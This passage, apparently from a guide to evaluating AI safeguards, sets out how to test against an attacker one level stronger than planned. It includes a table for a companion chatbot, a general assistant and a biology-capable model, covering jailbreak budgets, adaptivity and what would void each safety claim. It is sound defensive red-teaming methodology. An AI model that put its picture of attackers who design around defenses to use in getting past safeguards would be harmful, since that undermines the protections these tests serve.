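4. Write down what would void the safety claim, and what the provider will do if it happens.

Testing against an attacker one level stronger than planned measures how much the claim depends on having chosen the right attacker. If the system holds at the planned level but fails almost immediately at the next, a small mistake in the threat model could make the claim false, and so could a newly published tool that gives ordinary users the next level's abilities. Failing at the higher level doesn't void the original claim, but the provider should retest more often and prepare a response.

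The table applies the procedure to three systems. The entries are illustrative judgments, and the adaptivity levels come from the ladder described earlier.

| | Companion chatbot | General assistant | Model with dangerous biology knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ranked first | Encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm | Help with fraud or malware | Help with a weapon that could kill thousands |
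| Severity of one success | High for one person | Moderate, with several victims | Catastrophic |
| Shareability | Low for the harm, high for a jailbreak | High for techniques and code | High for techniques and answers |
| Main analysis | Expected failures among realistic users | Expected successes, with and without sharing | Worst attack within stated limits |
| Budget | 5,000 target calls over several months | 1,000 target calls in a weekend | 100,000 target calls over many accounts |
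| Knowledge | What the replies show, plus popular jailbreaks | The best public technique on a stated date | The design of the safeguards, plus expertise in biology |
| Adaptivity | Reads replies | Carries lessons over between conversations | Designs attacks around the defense |
| Test one level above | A user who carries lessons over | An attacker who designs around the defense | A team that trains an attack model against the defense |
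| What would void the claim | Failures become more common in long conversations than in the tests | A public jailbreak works on the current version and the provider can't patch it quickly | Anyone finds a universal jailbreak within the budget, or the weights leak |

The companion chatbot needs a larger budget than the general assistant because its users may talk to it every day for months. Most of them aren't trying to break the safeguards, so the analyst should count everyone who could be harmed, not only attackers. If the chatbot has 10 million users and one in 100,000 suffers a serious failure, that is 100 people. The fact that failures can't spread between users doesn't make 100 of them acceptable.

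For the biology model, the analyst may find no safeguards that pass. Choosing a weaker attacker would make the test easier without making the model safer. The provider should instead restrict access to the model, remove the dangerous knowledge or delay the release.
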